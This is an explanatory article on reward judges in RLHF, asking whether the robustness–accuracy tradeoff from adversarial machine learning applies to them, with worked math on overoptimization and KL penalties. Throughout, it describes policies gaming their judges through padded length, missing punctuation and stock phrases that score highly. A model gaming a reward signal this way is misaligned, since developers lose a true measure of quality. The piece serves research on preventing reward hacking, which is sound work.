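# The robustness–accuracy tradeoff from adversarial machine learning applied to reward judges

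## What are reward judges, adversarial examples and the robustness–accuracy tradeoff?

A reward judge is a learned model whose scores are used to train another model. People cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training, so developers use a judge that imitates their verdicts. Choosing the judge that is most accurate on examples with known answers does not always give good training results. One suggested explanation comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Researchers in that field found that image classifiers that resist such inputs often lose accuracy on ordinary ones, a pattern they call the robustness–accuracy tradeoff. If judges behave the same way, the most accurate judge might also be the easiest to exploit.

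### How a judge trains a policy

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$. In each training step, the policy samples some responses, the judge scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm uses only the judge's scores, not the responses' true quality. If the judge mistakenly gives a poor response a high score, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as a good response with the same score.

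Text judges come in three main kinds. A *reward model* is trained on human or model preferences to give each response a numerical score. A *verifier* checks whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, and can be a learned model or a set of fixed rules. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model with grading instructions and use its grade as the reward. Image scorers provide rewards for generated images.

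Reward models are at the centre of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fitting language models to human preferences. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model $R$ then learns scores that predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

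$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test cases that a judge gets right. A verifier is tested on answers with known labels. A reward model is tested on preference pairs and is right when it scores the preferred response higher, so random guessing gets 50%. Both accuracies are averages over responses collected before training began. Lambert, in lecture slides on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the judge is a learned model of data that itself captures preferences incompletely. Training also changes which responses the judge scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference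 data, and that good predictions on the old distribution don't guarantee good predictions on the new one.

### Optimization and reward hacking

How far the policy has moved matters, then, and the usual measure is the *KL divergence* from the *reference policy*, meaning the policy as it was before training against the judge:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

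The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy gives a set of responses a total probability of one in a thousand. A policy that produces only those responses, with the same relative frequencies, has a divergence of about 6.9 nats from the reference policy. Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

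*Best-of-n* sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a judge, and it doesn't change the policy's parameters. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 nats for 1,000 responses.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If the longer answer is always the better one in the preference data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. An *exploit* is a kind of response that the judge scores far above its true quality. Padded answers are one example. Bukharin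 and colleagues found stranger ones, in which popular reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

To study this one needs to know true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a *gold judge*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as the truth by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's own score went on climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed the curve

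$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on, among other things, the size of the judge. Researchers call the decline *overoptimization*, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it as the common course of events when the judge stays fixed. The gold judge is itself only a model, of course, so the method measures one judge's departure from another and misses whatever errors the gold judge makes about people.

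### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The classifier findings start from a different failure. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a model classifies correctly, next to a second version that looks the same to a person but that the model labels guacamole with 99% confidence. Inputs like the second photograph are called *adversarial examples*.

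To make the problem precise, researchers let the attacker add only a *bounded perturbation* to an input $x$, which is a change $\delta$ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, for instance, no pixel may shift by more than $\varepsilon$. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst allowed change. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

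Ordinary training minimizes the average loss $\mathcal{L}$, a penalty for wrong predictions, over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. *Adversarial training* minimizes the average of the worst loss that the attacker could cause. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

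For each training input, the inner maximization simulates an attacker by searching for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's loss. The outer minimization then updates the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on those altered inputs. The two steps alternate throughout training.

With full-sized training sets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training against stronger attackers led to lower accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy), although practice on hard cases might be expected to raise it. They also constructed a simple classification task in which any classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy must have robust accuracy near zero, because it relies on faint cues that the attacker can reverse.

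### The policy as an adversary

The idea that a model in training plays the role of the attacker goes back at least to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a machine learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The system gains from any flaw in how its designers specified the reward, while the reward function stays fixed. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. The paper proposes making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a human rates poorly. It also notes that learned rewards may be open to adversarial examples and suggests adversarial training as a partial remedy, since such examples are only one form of reward hacking.

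Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a broader argument on the comparison in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning an advanced AI system use a helper model to train or check the main one. Gleave knew of no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack, and even highly capable systems seemed vulnerable. He and his colleagues had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model, and the main system is trained to raise the reward model's score by any means, including exploits. The adversary may therefore be gradient descent alone, with no malice involved. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning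 on a learned reward, but low to medium for imitation learning, where the model only has to match demonstrations.

Gleave then introduced the tradeoff with results from ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs. The best ordinary classifier had reached 91.0% clean accuracy, while DensePure, the leading defence with provable guarantees in 2022, reached 84%, which ordinary classifiers had achieved four years earlier. Gleave calls this gap a "robustness tax" and infers that the most capable systems at any given time "may be particularly likely to be vulnerable". That inference is less secure than it looks, because Gleave also says that greater capability often improves robustness, and gives the pre-training of image classifiers as an example.

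The main reply appeared in the forum discussion of the essay, where a commenter agreed that a policy will exploit a fragile reward model but denied that RLHF therefore needs a robust one, because developers can keep collecting human feedback during training. When the policy finds an exploit, labellers see it among the responses they rate and mark it down, and the retrained judge stops rewarding it. The judge only has to be roughly right about what the current policy produces, rather than every conceivable response, until the next batch of labels arrives. On this view, the main drawback of a fragile judge is that it needs more labels, provided that the exploits do not also fool the labellers.

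Gleave accepted much of this but disputed how many human labels it would require. If people must correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels could grow exponentially, whereas a judge that generalized well would need only linear growth. Deliberate adversarial training had also left models open to attack, and Gleave saw no reason why the adversarial training that happens by accident in RLHF should work better.

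Jan Leike and colleagues had already recommended this repair, feedback during training, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In earlier experiments on Atari games, an agent trained against a frozen reward model, and the model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the actual game score plummeted.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the repair directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of labelling, judge training and policy training, with a gold judge in place of people. After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances, as long as each round restarted the policy from the reference. However, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under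 every variant they tried. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor had trouble recovering. These results support the reply, but the conditions were favorable because the gold judge supplied fresh labels on demand and no exploit could fool it, since its scores defined the truth.

Both sides of the exchange care about the responses that a policy might arrive at, and a theoretical result suggests they are right to. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that no non-trivial pair of reward functions is safe from hacking when every possible policy is allowed, so preventing hacking requires limiting the policies or the optimization. The relevant set is therefore the *reachable responses*, those that a given policy could learn to produce often under a given amount of optimization. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*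 (2026) still uses the adversarial framing, modeling RLHF as a game in which one player fits the reward model to the human data and the other, the policy, is the "adversary" that looks for the biggest exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies adversarial training to text reward models.

### Three separate claims

The comparison between judges and classifiers runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

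1. Average accuracy hides exploitable failures. A judge can be right about nearly every test case and still give top marks to some kind of bad response.
2. Making a judge robust costs accuracy. Training that removes exploits also makes the judge worse on ordinary responses.
3. More accurate judges tend to be less safe as rewards. Across a range of judges, those with higher clean accuracy lead to more reward hacking.

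A judge with high average accuracy can still fail badly when responses are optimized against it. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses contains a certain stock phrase, and that these responses are worthless. The judge scores them above everything else but ranks all other responses perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include the phrase, so the judge's clean accuracy is 99.8%. Yet a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one with the phrase, and best-of-n will then select such a response. Reinforcement learning could train the policy to use the phrase in every response.

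Suppose that the developers label some of these responses as bad and retrain the judge, which learns to penalize the phrase and otherwise ranks as before. This removes the exploit and raises clean accuracy to 100%. The judge became more robust without losing accuracy because its error about the phrase had never contributed to its accuracy, unlike the faint cues in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. A less accurate judge would not have been a safer choice to begin with. If it rewarded the same phrase and also misranked a tenth of the ordinary pairs, it would have had the same exploit and given worse guidance everywhere else.

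Removing the exploits from a real judge, though, may well reduce its accuracy. That tradeoff describes how one judge changes when its developers train it differently, so it does not imply that the more accurate of two judges is the more dangerous. Two judges on a leaderboard usually differ in size and training data as well, and the one with more of both could be more accurate and more robust.

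## Why can a robust classifier be less accurate?

Removing the stock-phrase exploit did not make the judge less accurate, but robustness does reduce accuracy when an attacker can manipulate the features that make a classifier accurate. Tsipras and colleagues built their classification task to show this, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

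Each input belongs to one of two equally likely classes, with label $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and has $d + 1$ features. The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution whose mean lies slightly on the label's side of zero:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1) \text{ independently}$$

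When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, $\eta y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This changes the feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which gives it the distribution of the opposite class. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The exact values agree with the rounder figures Tsipras and colleagues give, which are above 99% before the attack and at most 1% after it. The shift is small compared with each weak feature's standard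 deviation of 1. It is also too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Could a cleverer classifier have both advantages? The paper proves that none can. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

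The proof compares two error rates, each averaged over the two classes. Let $e_a$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature agrees with the label, and $e_c$ its error rate when the strong feature conflicts with it. The clean error is $p\,e_a + (1-p)\,e_c$, which is at most $\delta$ by assumption. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature was right. The result looks exactly like an ordinary conflict input from the opposite class. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would have got that conflict input wrong, which happens with probability $e_c$. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input with a wrong strong feature right with probability $e_a$. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

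$$p\,e_c + (1-p)\,e_a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,e_c + p\,e_a\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the first inequality uses $p \ge 1/2$. In other words, a classifier can beat 95% only by trusting the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, and the attacker can create such a conflict in the 95% of inputs where there was none.

Three classifiers illustrate the limit at $p = 0.95$. The most accurate possible classifier combines evidence from both kinds of feature.

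| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
| Best combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly, so more training data would not remove it. Changing the training objective does raise robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with a slightly larger $\eta$, a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, because each favours the correct label by only $\eta$ on average and the attacker can subtract $2\eta$. Both accuracies then become $p$.

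### The same task for a judge

Suppose the input is a response and the label is whether it is good. The strong feature is whether the answer is right, and the weak ones are cues such as length, tone and layout. A judge that combines the cues can be more accurate than one that only checks the answer. But a policy can change its tone and layout without correcting its answers. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tradeoff similarly. Using any predictive correlation, including a shortcut, can improve accuracy on a fixed distribution, while robustness requires predictions that hold up when the shortcuts stop being predictive.

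How well this task describes a reward judge depends first on why the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. If the labels are annotators' verdicts, the 5% could be cases in which annotators approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The cues can then raise accuracy above 95% only by predicting the annotators' mistakes, so a judge that ignores the cues loses measured accuracy without getting worse at recognizing right answers. If the labels are true, the 5% are the judge's own mistakes in checking answers. The cues then add information about which answers are right, and a judge that ignores them gets worse at recognizing right answers. A verifier that could always tell whether an answer was right would have $p = 1$ and would not need the cues.

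The assumption that the weak features are independent is harder to carry over to reward judges. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of them would raise the standard deviation of their average from 0.01 to about 0.1, and the average would have the correct sign only 62% of the time. The most accurate classifier would then almost always follow the strong feature, and the tradeoff would almost disappear. Cues in text are surely correlated, since longer answers tend to have more headings and lists. Unless single cues are much stronger than in the example, they would probably add a few points to a judge's accuracy rather than make it nearly perfect.

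The theorem's attacker differs from a policy too, because it makes good inputs look bad as well as bad inputs look good, while a policy gains only from looking good. Against a judge that averages the cues, this one-sided attack lowers accuracy to about 50% instead of 0.13%, because good responses still pass. The higher accuracy is of little use to a developer, since 99.87% of the bad responses pass as well. A policy also doesn't have to keep its changes below a fixed $\varepsilon$.

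### What robustness costs on real images

The constructed task shows that a tradeoff is possible but doesn't show that real data contain one. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% clean accuracy for an ordinary classifier, and 0% robust accuracy against an attacker who could shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against a weak attacker raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41%.

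Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. If the sign of the score $f(X)$ is the prediction and $\phi$ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows, TRADES minimizes

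$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes predictions that change when the attacker alters the input. The coefficient $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. When Zhang and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

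The split is true by definition for every classifier, so it can't explain why lowering the boundary error should raise the natural error. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the stability term pulls the predictions for the original and altered inputs together even when the original prediction is wrong. A judge trained this way could become consistently wrong about a response and all its variants.

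### Do the data force a tradeoff?

Zhang and colleagues also give a toy example in which inputs are points on a line and the label alternates between strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on ordinary points, but its robust accuracy is zero because the attacker can push any point into the next strip. Always answering "positive" gives 50% ordinary accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. The conflict is real but somewhat artificial, because a point in the next strip would normally have the other label, yet a robust classifier has to give both points the same one.

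*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) separates "relevant" perturbations, which change an input's true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. Liu argues that researchers often confuse different definitions of robustness, and that some of their claims contradict each other only for this reason. For example, a classifier that correctly changes its answer after a relevant perturbation is counted as fooled if it is scored against the old label, but as correct if the label is updated.

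If the usual attacks on images are irrelevant in this sense, a classifier could in principle resist them without losing accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this on four image datasets by finding the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes, where distance means the largest difference at any one pixel. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, about three times the radius, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Apart from a handful of such images, the smallest distance was more than twice the radius in all four datasets.

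They then proved that when classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can have both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius $r$. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A change smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

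The task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because its normal distributions overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification. They concede that they measured a finite set of images and that the full classes might come closer together, but they expect such close pairs to be rare. A larger limitation is that constructing the classifier in their proof requires knowing every possible member of each class, and the proof doesn't show how to learn that classifier from examples.

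The argument is also hard to extend from image classifiers to reward judges. A correct answer and a wrong one can differ by a single digit, and a robust judge must react to that digit while ignoring much larger changes in length and layout. No simple distance between texts measures whether a change affects quality.

### Learning a robust classifier from limited data

Even if robust and accurate classifiers exist for images, training may fail to find them because adversarially trained networks can generalize poorly. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one such network classified 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Its robust accuracy fell from about 93% on the training images to 43.5% on the test images, so it had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly. A common remedy is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during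 training. It raised both accuracies for some robust methods but didn't close the accuracy gap with ordinary training.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how training for robustness can reduce accuracy even when every added example is correct. They study linear regression in which the true weights predict every target exactly. Suppose that the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and that the existing data don't constrain either weight. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data, so it sets both to 0. It then receives one correct example in which both features equal 1 and the target is 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error on the first weight but makes the second weight, which was correct, wrong. If the second feature has more than three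 times the variance of the first in ordinary inputs, the average error goes up. Enough further examples would correct both weights.

On this account, the tradeoff comes from having too little data. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training could improve accuracy with small training sets and reduce it with full ones. Both findings can hold if the drop first grows and then shrinks as training data increases, as concurrent theoretical work cited by Raghunathan's team predicts for weak attackers.

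Raghunathan's team also tested a remedy, robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second classifier trains adversarially on these together with the original data. Adding 500,000 images this way raised clean accuracy from 87.3% under plain adversarial training to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary classifier had 95.2% clean accuracy, so robust self-training recovered a little over half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Adversarial training against rotations and small translations raised both robust accuracy, from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

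They argue more generally that infinite data would eliminate any tradeoff when people don't notice the perturbations, because a person is then both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that a robust classifier can exist but be practically impossible to learn. In their construction, all features but one are random signs, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A classifier that reads only this feature has 100% clean accuracy, but a slight perturbation erases the sign. A classifier that knows the rule is perfectly accurate and robust, but learning an arbitrary rule requires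 seeing nearly every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. With 1,000 training examples and 16 sign features, a learner sees at most 1.5% of the combinations and can do little better than guess under attack.

A judge of mathematical proofs may be in a similar position. Whether a proof is valid depends only on its steps, so a robust judge exists in principle. But learning to check the steps probably takes far more examples than learning what valid proofs usually look like.

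*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that, in practice, the robust ones are still substantially less accurate on clean images. The robust ImageNet models it lists have clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.6% for its ordinary reference model. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the tradeoff "hard to handle" and offers several of the older explanations without choosing among them.

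### Predictive features and bugs

The weak features in the constructed task are brittle, but they are not errors, since they do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers comes from features like these. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is non-robust if the attacker can cancel or reverse that correlation:

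$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Each weak feature in the task fits the definition, with a correlation of $\eta$ before the attack and $-\eta$ after it.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "ship", and most labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images, and it got 63.3% right on the unaltered test set, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The small alterations must have carried information that holds for real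 images.

Predictive but non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that instead exploit blind spots of one particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe tasks where ordinary training picks up non-robust features even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds that classifier. Non-robust features make a classifier vulnerable, but they force a tradeoff only when robust features can't replace them.

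The distinction between bugs and features helps predict how much accuracy a judge will lose from a repair. A reward model that gives high marks to responses without punctuation most likely has a bug, and removing it should barely reduce accuracy, as with the stock phrase. A preference for long answers is more likely to be a feature, because annotators often prefer the longer of two answers. A judge that stops using length will agree with annotators less often, unless it gets better at recognizing what made the longer answers good.

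## How can a nearly perfect judge become a bad reward?

A judge that wrongly gives high scores to responses with missing punctuation can still have nearly perfect clean accuracy, because clean accuracy is measured on responses from the reference policy, which rarely omits punctuation. Optimization changes how often each kind of response appears, so a mistake that affected one response in 10,000 before training may affect most responses afterwards if training makes the misjudged responses much more likely.

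### How much an average error can grow

Let $e(y) \ge 0$ be the judge's error on a response $y$ to some fixed prompt. It could be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, or the distance between the judge's score and the true quality. Suppose that training makes no response more than $C$ times likelier than before, so that $\pi(y) \le C\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for every $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; C \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e(y) = C\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e].$$

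If the *density ratio* $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ never exceeds $C$, the expected error under the trained policy $\pi$ is at most $C$ times the expected error under the original policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

For best-of-$n$, $C$ is at most $n$ because the method can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. A judge that errs on one response in 10,000 therefore errs on at most 10% of the responses it selects from batches of 1,000.

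At ordinary levels of accuracy, the bound soon becomes useless as $C$ grows. If a judge is 99% accurate and $C = 100$, the bound on its error is 100%. No better bound holds in general, because a policy that produces only the misjudged 1% makes each of those responses exactly 100 times more likely. A judge would need an original error below one in 100,000 to guarantee an error below 10% at $C = 10{,}000$. A developer would have to check about 300,000 responses and find no errors to confirm that with 95% confidence by sampling.

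### What a KL penalty does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes the KL divergence instead of limiting the density ratio directly. If $r(y)$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

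where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

*GARDO* (2025), which studies reward hacking in image generators, compares the probabilities of two outputs under this optimum:

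$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

A lead of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.05$. Under the penalty, the odds grow by the same factor even when the judge awards the lead by mistake.

### Two judges under the same pressure

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time. One response in 10,000 is a worthless exploit, and the rest are ordinary wrong answers. Judge A scores right answers 1, ordinary wrong answers 0 and exploits 1.5. Judge B has no exploit, but it scores a random 10% of wrong answers 1, the same as right answers, and the rest 0. If a score of at least 1 counts as a pass, Judge A is 99.99% accurate and Judge B is 93% accurate.

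Under Judge A at $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives right answers a weight of $0.3\,e^{10} \approx 6{,}608$, exploits $0.0001\,e^{15} \approx 327$, and ordinary wrong answers 0.7, so about 95% of the policy's output is right. At $\beta = 0.05$, right answers have a weight of $0.3\,e^{20} \approx 1.5 \times 10^8$ and exploits have $0.0001\,e^{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$, so exploits make up 88% of the output.

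| $\beta$ | Judge A: right | Judge A: exploits | Judge A: divergence from reference | Judge B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.03% | 0.1 nats | 49.9% |
| 0.2 | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.1 nats | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.4 nats | 81.1% |
| 0.05 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 7.9 nats | 81.1% |

Which judge is safer depends on the optimization pressure. Judge A gives the better policy until $\beta$ falls to about 0.076, and Judge B gives the better one below that. Judge B's policy stops changing because Judge B scores false passes the same as right answers. Extra pressure removes the answers that fail but leaves 30 right answers for every 7 false passes.

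Best-of-n shows the same reversal. With Judge A, the share of right answers peaks at 99.7% when n is about 23, then falls to 90% at 1,000 samples and 37% at 10,000. With Judge B, the share levels off at 81%. Judge A's share drops below that at about 2,100 samples.

An ordinary test would probably not warn the developer. A random sample of 3,000 responses has a 74% chance of containing no exploit, and Judge A would then get a perfect result. The policy also doesn't have to change much. The 7.9 nats in the last row is far less than the roughly 200 nats at which the gold score fell below zero in the first round of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

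The example shows that a more accurate judge *can* be less safe. Judge A is dangerous because its error outscores the right answers and the pressure is strong enough to make up for the error's rarity, not because it is accurate. If Judge B's false passes scored 1.5 instead of 1, its policy would be right only 3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and Judge B would be much worse than Judge A despite being less accurate. If the developer capped Judge A's scores at 1, exploits would only tie with right answers. Its policy would then be right 99.97% of the time under strong pressure, and it would beat Judge B at every $\beta$.

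A pass-or-fail verdict works like the cap. As the penalty weakens, the KL-regularized optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that pass, so no response's probability grows by more than a factor of one over the pass rate, which is 2.7 for Judge B. This protection is weaker on hard prompts. If the reference policy is right only once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all of Judge B's passes are false, and the policy optimized against it is right about 0.1% of the time. The policy optimized against the capped Judge A would still be right about 50% of the time if exploits were equally rare on those prompts.

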